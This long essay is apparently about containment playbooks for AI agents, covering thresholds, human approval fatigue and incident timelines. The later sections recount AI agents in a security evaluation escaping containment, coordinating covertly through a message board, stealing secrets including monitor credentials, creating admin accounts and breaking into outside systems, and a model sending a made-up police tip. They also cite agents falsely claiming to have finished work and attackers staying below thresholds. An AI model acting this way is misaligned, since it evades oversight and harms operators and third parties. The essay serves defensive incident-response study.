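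Local knowledge is another reason for caution. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), based on researchers' work inside a security operations centre, found that sorting alerts was repetitive but the final decision depended on knowing the organisation. An employee may know that refunds have tripled because of a product recall, which the playbook's author couldn't have known about.

None of the studies of security analysts tested them under controlled time pressure, the condition that matters most here. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) wrote that little is known about how junior analysts investigate alerts.

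### Exercises and hindsight

The result of an exercise is almost meaningless if staff choose the threshold afterwards. Suppose the retailer stages one attack among 19 healthy sessions and scores all 20 with a worthless signal. Once staff have seen the scores, they can always set the threshold just low enough to catch the attack.

Because the signal is worthless, the attack is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. One time in ten it will rank first or second, and the threshold will then produce at most one false alarm. If staff have ten independent signals to choose from, the chance that at least one looks this good is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. In that case they would report a detector that caught the attack with at most one false alarm, but it would catch fewer than one in ten new attacks.

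Scientists have the same problem when they can try many analyses and publish the one that gives the result they want. Pre-registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers file a dated plan of their hypothesis, measurements and analysis before they see the data. They can still run other analyses but must label the results as exploratory. A defender can do the same by saving a dated copy of the playbook before the exercise and scoring the exercise against that copy. The thresholds may still be poorly chosen, but the defender can then find that out from the exercise.

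Staff should keep to the saved thresholds until the exercise ends. If a threshold proves unworkable partway through, for example because it stops every healthy session, they should end the exercise and record a failure. Similarly, a clinical trial's monitoring board can stop the trial early under criteria written before it began.

Teams run exercises so that they can revise their thresholds afterward. Rerunning the old logs with a new threshold is a useful check, but the threshold was chosen to fit those logs, so it also needs to be tested in a new exercise, preferably with a different attack.

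Stevens and colleagues followed roughly this pattern. They ran three exercises and revised the playbooks after the second, adding exact commands and notes on whom to tell what. They counted a response as successful if it took less than 140 minutes, based on a CrowdStrike estimate of how long many attackers need to extend their access.

| Exercise | Experienced staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|
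| December 2019, password guessing | Two noticed in 10 and 12 minutes and finished within an hour | One missed the alert at least 19 times and noticed after 14 days |
| January 2020, misused credential | One finished in 65 minutes | The same person had not noticed after 11 days |
| March 2020, misused credential, revised playbooks | None took part | Two noticed in 3 and 5 minutes and finished in 90 and 104 minutes |

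The improvement is striking, but only five people took part in this part of the study, and the playbooks weren't all that had changed. Juniors could now ask senior colleagues for help, staff had walked through both kinds of attack in a discussion beforehand, and the March exercise repeated January's attack. The technician who finished in 104 minutes had joined only two weeks earlier, so that result, at least, doesn't come from practice in the earlier exercises.

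The comparison with pre-registration does not hold in a real incident. A scientist who completes a badly planned analysis wastes some time, but a retailer that sticks to a bad threshold during an attack may lose its customers' data. Responders therefore need some freedom to depart from the playbook.

### China's stock-market circuit breaker

Stock exchanges have used preset thresholds for decades. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by a set amount, so that traders have time to think. China introduced one on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank.

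China's stock market circuit breaker closed the market early on its first day. According to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), the first halt came at about 13:13, and prices plunged again when trading resumed. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) reports that on 7 January the halt came at 9:42, 12 minutes after the opening, and the market closed for the day at around 10:00. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) puts the day's trading at 13 minutes, so the market reached the 7% limit only about a minute after trading resumed.

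China's regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, saying that its harm had outweighed its benefit, although it was not the main reason for the slump. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the triggers were too low and too close together. US exchanges set theirs higher and much further apart, pausing trading at falls of 7% and 13% and closing for the day at 20%. In March 2020, the US market reached the first trigger on four days but never the second.

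Wang, Kim and colleagues concluded that China's trading halts slowed the market in finding a price and contributed to volatility. They also discuss the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so help cause it. Economists disagree about whether this happened in China. Prices might have fallen anyway, because a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) cites predictions that these shareholders might sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares.

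Thresholds for agents also need to be spaced apart. If one more anomaly moves a session from a rate limit to termination, staff get almost none of the time the rate limit was meant to give them. The magnet effect applies less often to agents, because an agent following a hidden instruction has no access to its suspicion score. But a person using a stolen token may notice the rate limit and go straight for the most valuable data, so the gateway should already be holding irreversible actions by then.

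China's regulator also abandoned its commitment to the 5% and 7% trading halts within a week, and it was probably right to. It made that decision in the evening, after the market had closed, rather than during trading between the two triggers.

### Where fixed thresholds fail

A playbook can't cover an incident that its author never imagined. Cisoteria's *Beyond the Playbook* describes a case where malware infected the cellular modems of a campus payment system. No playbook covered it, so the analysts worked out a response together. The account is a security company's retelling of other people's research and doesn't compare outcomes, but such cases certainly occur. Even a playbook that fits the incident can hinder responders. One experienced participant in the exercises run by Stevens and colleagues said that, after a certain point, consulting the playbook only slowed the response.

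The usual reply is to base the conditions on the agent's next action instead of the type of attack. A rule that holds outgoing emails containing customer data works whether the cause is an injected instruction, a tampered tool or an unknown type of attack. This approach still fails if the harmful action looked harmless to whoever wrote the rule.

Attackers can also learn a threshold and stay below it. If the playbook responds to more than $500 of refunds to one customer in an hour, an attacker who takes two $180 refunds each hour never triggers it and collects $8,640 in a day. Adding a limit of $1,000 a day reduces the loss to $900. The operator can keep the exact figures out of the agent's context and out of public documents, but a patient attacker may find them by trial and error. It seems safer to choose thresholds assuming that attackers know them, and to check how much harm is possible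 just below each one.

Automatic containment can cause an outage. Experts who reviewed the playbooks for Stevens and colleagues criticised several that automatically disabled accounts during password guessing, because this could lock out the administrators needed for the response. An attacker might also trigger the lockout deliberately. Narrower responses reduce this risk, and Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to revoke one connection within minutes without taking down the whole application.

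The retailer could also cap the number of sessions that software may end in an hour. But a cap helps an attacker who hijacks many sessions at once, so the software should rate-limit any session above the cap instead of doing nothing.

### Departing from the playbook

An asymmetric override rule is meant to keep the benefits of deciding in advance while leaving room for judgement. Responders may go beyond the playbook whenever they think it necessary, but they may do less than it requires only if a named person records a reason. For example, if the playbook calls for revoking the agent's refund tool, a responder can end the session without asking anyone but needs a signature to leave the tool in place.

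Allowing responders to contain an agent more strictly than the playbook requires, but not less, helps them resist pressure to keep the service running. It also lets them react to a new kind of attack for which the playbook is too lenient. It does little to help when the playbook is too strict.

Letting staff go beyond the playbook can be harmful. After a single alert, ending the session has an expected loss about 66 units higher than revoking the refund tool. If nervous staff end the session after one in ten of the 1,089 alerts in 100,000 sessions, the extra loss is about 7,200 units, more than seven times the harm of a hijack that triggers an alert but gets no other response. Staff should probably be free to add only steps that affect just the suspect agent and are easy to reverse. Otherwise they could disable an identity that twenty other agents share, which could stop the whole business.

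Requiring a signature for leniency may also make employees too cautious. Someone who signs and turns out to be wrong can be blamed for the leak, while nobody gets much blame for leaving a healthy agent in quarantine all afternoon. Employees may therefore refuse to sign even when they are fairly sure the alarm is false. They may also be poor at recognising false alarms. In *ContextBuddy*, participants working alone correctly identified none of the detector's false alarms, compared with 53.8% when they had one version of the software's guidance. This suggests that a recorded reason should cite specific evidence, such as an order that explains the odd look-up, because "business need" would fit any case.

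People can also avoid the signature by lowering the grade of evidence. If a manager decides that two alerts are "really the same anomaly", the playbook then requires only an alert, and no override appears in the record. Software should therefore assign the initial grade, and lowering it should need the same signature as doing less than the playbook requires.

Staff should also log the cases where they went further than the playbook required, in a short note written afterwards so that it doesn't delay the response. Otherwise, the retailer would only have records of staff finding the playbook too strict, and would tend to make its thresholds too lenient.

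## When should a human decide, and what happens while the agent waits?

Escalation passes a decision to a named person who has the authority to make it. It can accompany any response, so the retailer can page its duty manager when it raises an alert, applies a rate limit or ends a session.

That person's decision depends on when the page arrives. If the tool gateway is holding a risky call, the manager approves or refuses it, and an answer is useful only if it comes within minutes. If software has already contained the agent, the manager reviews what happened and keeps, lifts or tightens the restriction. Restoring access is a separate decision. It can usually wait, and a mistake may restart the attack, so the retailer can require more evidence and a more senior decision-maker.

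### Decisions to leave to people

OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), recommends limiting automated response to bounded containment steps approved in advance, and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to people. Four decisions should usually be left to people.

The first is whether to let an agent do something irreversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request and then couldn't reverse the change. An approval step might have prevented the removal. A person is needed only to allow an irreversible action, so software can block one without asking anyone.

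People should also decide on shutdowns that affect many users. Stopping one session delays some customers, but disabling every agent could close the retailer's customer service. It may be unclear who has the authority to do that. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer would stop an AI system built into business software. The retailer should settle this in its contract with the vendor.

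A person also needs to approve any notice to regulators, customers or the public, because the facts are often uncertain and nobody can fully withdraw a mistaken notice. Software can draft the notice and track the legal deadline.

The last decision is when to restart. In their October practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA advise resuming only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should first check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. Senior approval makes sense when a laboratory restarts a powerful unreleased model, but a security supervisor is probably senior enough to approve restarting one customer-service session.

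### Should the agent keep working while it waits?

Suppose that a healthy agent costs *k* for every minute it is idle, and a compromised one does harm at rate *m* for every minute it works. Over a wait of *T* minutes, holding the agent has an expected cost of (1 − p)kT, and letting it work has an expected cost of pmT. Holding is therefore better when

p > k / (k + m).

This is the earlier threshold formula with costs per minute. The length of the wait cancels out, so the retailer doesn't need to know how quickly the manager will answer. With *k* = 2 and *m* = 50, the threshold is 2/52, or about 3.8%. One alert from the retailer's hypothetical detector means an 8.3% probability of compromise, which is above the threshold, so the agent should stop while it waits.

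A single irreversible action changes the result. If a compromised agent would also email out the customer list during the wait, doing a one-off harm *H*, the threshold becomes

kT / (kT + mT + H).

The wait no longer cancels out, because the idle cost grows with time while *H* stays the same. With *H* = 1,000, the thresholds are:

| Length of wait | Hold the agent when p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2% |
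| 10 minutes | 1.3% |
| 1 hour | 2.9% |
| 8 hours | 3.7% |

If a reviewer responds quickly, it is therefore worth holding an agent on much weaker evidence. At 0.4%, the probability assumed earlier for a single anomaly, holding the whole agent makes sense only if someone answers within about two minutes. It is usually better to hold only the email, as in the retailer's matrix. That works only if the gateway can recognise the irreversible action, which is harder with a coding agent that has a general command line.

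The two rates may also change over time. If an attacker can take everything of value in the first ten minutes and there is no separate one-off harm, the threshold for an hour's wait is 120 / (120 + 500), or about 19%. The retailer can reduce *k* by handling the rest of the queue in a new session that doesn't contain the suspicious email.

### When nobody answers

The playbook should give the first person paged a time limit, name a deputy and specify what happens if neither responds. For example, the duty manager might have five minutes and the deputy another five. If each answers 80% of pages in time, and their absences are independent, both will miss 4% of pages. But they will often be away at the same time, for example on a weekend, which is when the monitoring alerts came in SANS's July example. A deputy in another time zone is therefore more useful than a colleague on the same shift,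 provided the deputy has the same authority as the duty manager.

If no human responds in time, the default should be to keep the restriction or tighten it. If the gateway released a held email when the time ran out, an attacker could get it sent by striking at night or by producing more requests than the reviewers could handle. An unanswered request for approval should count as a refusal, and a quarantined session should stay in quarantine. The playbook should tighten a restriction that still lets harm through. The rate limit in the earlier example allows up to 35 actions in ten minutes, so the playbook should replace it with a hold if the probability of compromise is above the holding threshold.

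This default can cause a large loss if the agent is healthy. At *k* = 2, eight idle hours overnight add up to a loss of 960, nearly as much as the one-off harm in the example. Starting a new session to handle the queue avoids most of that loss while the suspect session stays on hold.

Approvals should expire as well. If a manager approves an email at 9:50 and the agent tries to send it at noon, the gateway should require a new approval, because the evidence may have changed.

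### How carefully do people check?

All of this assumes that the person who answers makes a reasonably good decision, but users of coding agents, who may see dozens of permission requests a day, often don't.

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

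Anthropic was testing its own alternative, a classifier that reviews each command automatically and blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has an interest in the result and doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than real developers. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

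Surveys suggest that carelessness is common outside the laboratory too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Awareness training alone may therefore not help much. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative.

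*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) had only 16 participants, but 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a retailer turned repeated approvals into permanent permissions, those permissions might reflect its staff's fatigue.

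### Alert overload among security analysts

The figures for analysts are less reliable. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites estimates that a typical large security operations centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false, but these are second-hand and lack a sample size.

Unaided participants in the *ContextBuddy* test took three minutes per alert. At that rate, 17,000 alerts would take 850 hours, or a full working week for about 21 analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. If a team of eight spent 40 hours each per week only on these alerts, that rate would be about 62%.

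An operator can directly measure the share of alerts its team never reviews. If that share is six in ten, most pages to a human will end in the default response, so whoever writes the playbook should choose that default as carefully as any threshold.

### Asking less often

Asking people for approval less often can make things worse if the wrong prompts are removed. *Approve What, Exactly? (2026)* simulated several approval policies, assuming that each prompt makes a person more likely to approve the next. Under a policy with prompts only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions that no longer needed approval accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. Splitting a payment into small pieces always worked unless the policy also limited the total, for example with a daily refund limit. The exact percentages mean little because the fatigue model is an assumption.

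A human could also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to read plans more carefully, although some of the difference may come from disagreements about the work. A plan for the morning's queue would also predate the 9:40 email, but approving it protects the retailer only if the gateway then blocks actions outside the plan.

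Narrow permissions can replace many repeated approval requests. A user might let an agent email only addresses at one company. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants gave permissions with such limits 3.5 times as often when the software offered that option. Sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed environment, allow harmless actions without a prompt. However, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that sandboxes protect users only when someone has configured them correctly.

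Standing rules work only if they decide some cases in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took seven actions beyond its assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Those who wrote rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer, largely because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", and they then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope requests that reached them. Yan added some participants only to the group that wrote rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, if every entry in a playbook is "ask a person", very little has been decided before the incident.

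Anthropic's system returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. That may suit a developer whose agent is stuck, but a security playbook that treats repeated blocks as evidence of compromise should have the gateway hold the session and show the reviewer every blocked action.

### What the approver needs to see

An approval prompt that shows only the agent's next action can leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

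They tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
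| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from providing more information. Whether stating the consequence helped further is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points with an interval that includes zero. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the reviewers also had good reason to be suspicious. In Anthropic's test, one dangerous command appeared among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real work and probably explains part of the much worse result.

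A consequence statement also has to be correct. In a separate test, the monitor behind this display detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so about one in ten would have reached a reviewer without a warning. When the monitor's record is incomplete, the system reports the result as unknown and its gate blocks the action.

OpenAI's guide recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and Salerno and colleagues add whether the action is reversible. For the 9:40 email, the request could read: "Send three customers' addresses and order histories to a mailbox that belongs to no customer. The agent opened these accounts after reading a complaint that mentions none of them. Nobody can recall this email once it is sent. If nobody answers by 9:51, the gateway will refuse to send it." Links to the complaint and the account records would let the manager check each statement.

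The gateway and the account system should supply these facts, because an agent following a hidden instruction may also repeat a cover story from it, such as that the customer asked for the details to go to an accountant. Uncompromised agents give wrong reports too. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga recommends treating what an agent says as a claim. The manager can check the accountant story against the customer's own messages or call the number on file, but shouldn't ask the agent to confirm it.

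## What do real incidents show about containment?

Companies rarely publish their playbooks, so readers of incident reports usually have to infer whether the response followed a rule set in advance. An automatic alert means somebody chose its trigger beforehand. A restriction that grows as staff learn more suggests improvisation. Often a company reports only what it did and when, which is consistent with either a preset rule or improvisation.

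### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a chat agent, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift holds OAuth tokens as its credentials for those connections. In 2025 an intruder stole the tokens without misleading the model.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of Salesforce data to between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens on 20 August, two days after the last known theft from Salesforce. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company had detected the problem that same day, so the response was fast once it began. Salesloft said it acted "out of an abundance of caution", which doesn't show whether a rule required the revocation.

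The first assessment was also too narrow. Salesloft told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had used other Drift tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's connection to its office software. Larsen and colleagues then advised every customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

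By then, responders had known for eight days that an intruder held some of Drift's tokens. When some of the credentials stored in one system are stolen, the rest are much more likely to have been stolen too, so it seems better to revoke them all at once. If the other tokens turn out to be safe, the only harm is that customers had to reconnect.

Salesloft invalidated the OAuth tokens it managed, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at the connected service. The OpenCode users whose keys for outside AI providers leaked in October 2026 presumably had to do the same. In such cases the vendor's warning is part of the containment, because customers have no reason to act until they receive it.

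Mandiant, the Google security firm Salesloft hired to investigate, dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. The intruder may therefore have kept some access to Drift's own systems for 16 days after the tokens stopped working, although the end date could simply mark the shutdown.

### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025), an internet-infrastructure company, published the most detailed timeline of any Drift customer. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent the next four and a half days studying it. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in a bulk export that took three minutes and 22 seconds.

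Nobody could have reviewed an alert in time to stop that export, but a preset rule could have blocked the intruder during the earlier activity. Genuine Drift traffic came only from known network addresses, and Salesloft later told its partners to treat any other successful login with a Drift token as suspect. Both addresses the intruder used at Cloudflare are on Salesloft's list of malicious addresses. A rule blocking unknown addresses would have applied at the first login and probably raised few false alarms. An ordinary rate limit would have been less effective, because the theft took a single export job and the intruder had checked the account's usage limits beforehand.

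Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August and took the steps they recommended. By 25 August it had more information and went further, disabling Drift's account, removing all Salesloft software and disconnecting every outside service from Salesforce. Cloudflare describes a company-wide response under a single command, so it probably had a procedure for organising people, but it seems to have decided how much to disconnect during the incident.

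Salesloft had already cut off the intruder on 20 August, so the remaining danger was in the stolen text, because customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support messages. Cloudflare searched the text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. Replacing them probably prevented more harm than removing Drift did. Cloudflare told the affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export.

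Elastic, a software company that also used Drift, started its incident-response protocols after the public disclosure, without waiting for a notice that it was affected. It found one exposed email account. Elastic's response is the clearest sign of an existing procedure among the Drift customers, though the company doesn't say what triggers that procedure.

### A restriction wider than the compromise

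Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that the company tightened its restrictions in steps, disabling Drift's connection on 27 August and those of all other Salesloft products on 28 August, "as a precautionary measure". Each step followed new information, so the steps were probably not fixed in advance.

The second step affected a separate product, Salesloft's main sales platform. Its users could still make calls and send email, but new activity no longer reached Salesforce, and the forecasting tools were unavailable. Salesloft's own AI agents kept running on data from the last synchronisation. Mandiant later found only limited reconnaissance on the platform and confirmed that it was technically separate from Drift.

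Salesloft published those findings on 6 September, and Salesforce reconnected every Salesloft integration except Drift the next day (Martin, *Salesforce re-enables Salesloft integrations except Drift following hacks*). In hindsight, the main platform had spent ten days in false containment. The precaution was still reasonable, because on 28 August nobody had verified that the intruder couldn't move from one product to the other.

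Salesloft's staff had to reconcile the data with each customer before synchronisation could restart, because the two systems had run separately while disconnected. Drift came back on 16 September with its core chat and reporting functions, and Salesloft gradually restored its connections to other services.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

No outsider directed the agents in the next case, but it called for much the same containment. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

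OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists several chances to act sooner. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They saw agents using an internal software-package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

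A preset condition triggered the alert, but the advice seems to have been a judgement made on the spot. The advice was probably wrong by the holding formula in the previous section. Pausing a test leaves some computers idle but doesn't keep customers waiting, so weak evidence is enough to justify a pause. But the test was meant to elicit hacking, so staff may have found signs of it unremarkable.

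On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the package service offline, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator access. That day OpenAI shut down the compromised service, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, which was a sensible quarantine whether or not a playbook called for it.

The restart was the bigger mistake. OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The repairs had closed the routes that responders knew about, but incident-response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the message board, which on-call staff had found eight days before the shutdown. Those staff needed a way to pass on what they knew before anyone approved the restart.

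The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and the last action OpenAI lists there took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI-assisted monitoring revealed the compromise. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police. It also changed its alerting so that a severe signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

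Hugging Face's investigators wanted language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Few playbooks would cover this problem. The investigators switched to a model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

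### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained full control of a machine outside their container.

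The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, as did the export from Cloudflare and most of the break-in at Hugging Face. This may be a coincidence, and OpenAI doesn't blame the delay on staffing. Still, the pattern suggests that a retailer should rehearse its response on a Sunday morning as well as in working hours.

Stopping a single agent would have achieved little. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showing that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI therefore had to stop the whole evaluation. In the first hours of 20 July, it also disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

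The restrictions then widened over nine days:

- **20 July:** OpenAI blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere, cut off outbound network access and told Hugging Face what it had found.
- **23 July:** Staff reported that all work using the affected family of models had stopped.
- **25 July:** OpenAI ended training and inference for the main model involved and for models derived from it.
- **29 July:** Staff found and shut down one more version of the model that had still been running.

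OpenAI says it took some of the first measures in response to preliminary findings, which suggests it improvised them. The version found on 29 July shows why responders need an inventory of running models before they declare an incident contained.

Restoring service is also harder after uninstructed behaviour. Starting a new session without the injected text removes the immediate cause of a prompt injection, but if the model acted without instruction, a new session with the same model may behave as the old one did. Some of the agents that built the July message board had trained during the weeks when an earlier board was available, and may have learned to use one. OpenAI locked away the affected models and said it would approve each use separately, with conditions on networks, prompts and monitoring. It described a similar approach in July, when it restored limited access to a paused model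 built for long tasks and added monitoring.

### Would a narrower response have been enough?

TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the data-analytics company ThoughtSpot, argues that companies need to be able to revoke an agent's access to one system without disturbing the rest. The Drift case mostly supports this. Revoking the tokens ended the intruder's known access to Salesforce data, and in hindsight Salesforce didn't also need to disconnect Salesloft's main sales platform.

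OpenAI had less success with a fairly narrow response on 5 July, and agents were back on the internet within three days. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Narrow revocation works only if responders know everything that needs revoking. Otherwise, they should start with a wider restriction and relax it as they rule things out, as Salesforce did.

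### A pause rule that didn't pause the next run

After the incident, OpenAI wrote a clearer rule. Teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff apparently looked for a reason to stop. Under this rule, the teams would have been expected to pause the activity on 19 July about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

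OpenAI listed this rule among its changes in August. The training run described earlier, which staff had expected to stop automatically, came a month later. OpenAI stopped it manually, but late, then imposed a wider pause and announced Control Room in November. A written expectation was evidently not enough without software to enforce it or a person who knew the decision was theirs.

### Harm that nobody noticed for months

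Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its models had reached real systems during security tests. According to TechRadar, a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in a simulation. A separate TechRadar article, by the Mitiga co-founder who criticised the October guidance, says that one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The company didn't detect this for 72 days.

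As with the retailer's outgoing email, the only useful containment step would have been to hold the message before it went out.

The Services Australia case shows how late notification can leave an affected organisation little time to save evidence. OpenAI's agents gained access to the agency's Medicare portal on 18 June, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. TechRadar notes that many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so an agency with that policy would have had six days to save the earliest records. The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it then took to tell anyone, so a playbook needs a separate deadline for notification.

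### The cases compared

In the table, "rule" means the published accounts point to a condition or procedure set beforehand, and "improvised" means staff seem to have decided at the time. "Unclear" means the accounts support neither reading. A dash means the accounts discussed here give no date for that step.

| Step | Drift, Salesloft's response (2025) | Drift, Cloudflare's response (2025) | Hugging Face, OpenAI's response (2026) | OpenAI training run (September 2026) | Services Australia (2026) | Anthropic police tip (2026) |
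|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | 8 August | 12 August | 11 July | September | 18 June | 18 July |
| Detection | 20 August; unclear | 23 August, through the vendors | 19 July, after earlier alerts; rule | Within 15 minutes; rule | – | About 28 September; unclear |
| First restriction | 20 August; unclear | 23 August, on the vendors' advice | 19 July; unclear | About 2.5 hours later; improvised | – | – |
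| Fullest containment | 5 September; improvised | By 25 August; improvised | 29 July; improvised | Wider pause; unclear | – | – |
| Notification | From 20 August; unclear | 2 September; unclear | 20 July; unclear | – | 10 September; unclear | – |
| Restoration | From 16 September; unclear | 26 to 29 August; unclear | Case by case; rule written afterwards | – | – | – |

The rules all concern detection. None of these accounts shows software restricting an agent at a preset threshold, which is the central idea of graduated containment. In the September run, OpenAI's staff believed they had such a mechanism, but it didn't work. The cases are therefore better evidence of the delays that preset containment is meant to remove than of how well it works.

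### What the cases can't show

Published incidents are not a representative sample. The Mitiga co-founder counts about 30 cases disclosed by four AI companies between July and October 2026, and puts the real number at more than 80. His company sells security services and the larger figure is his own tally, but some cases certainly go unreported. Quickly contained incidents are probably the most under-reported. If a retailer's gateway blocks one suspicious email and nothing leaks, the retailer has little reason to publish a timeline. The average delay is therefore likely to be longer in published cases than in all cases.

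The companies also wrote most of the record themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the models behaved for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision on 27 June not to stop the run, the first shutdown on 5 July and the slow response on 19 July, so the public depends on OpenAI's account of all three.

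The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR is asking for outside researchers to be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts and rerun the models. Interviews could establish, for example, whether the on-call staff in June had any written criterion for stopping a run.

Even complete records wouldn't show what a different response would have achieved. Outside commentary, such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), emphasises the missed warnings. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented the break-in, but other runs were using the same package service, and the models might have found another way out when testing resumed.

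OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning exactly what the agents had done, and a page helps only if somebody then stops the run. The address rule suggested for Cloudflare has the same weakness, since it is easy to pick a rule that catches an attack whose details are already public. An intruder who met that rule on 12 August might have given up or looked for a way around it.

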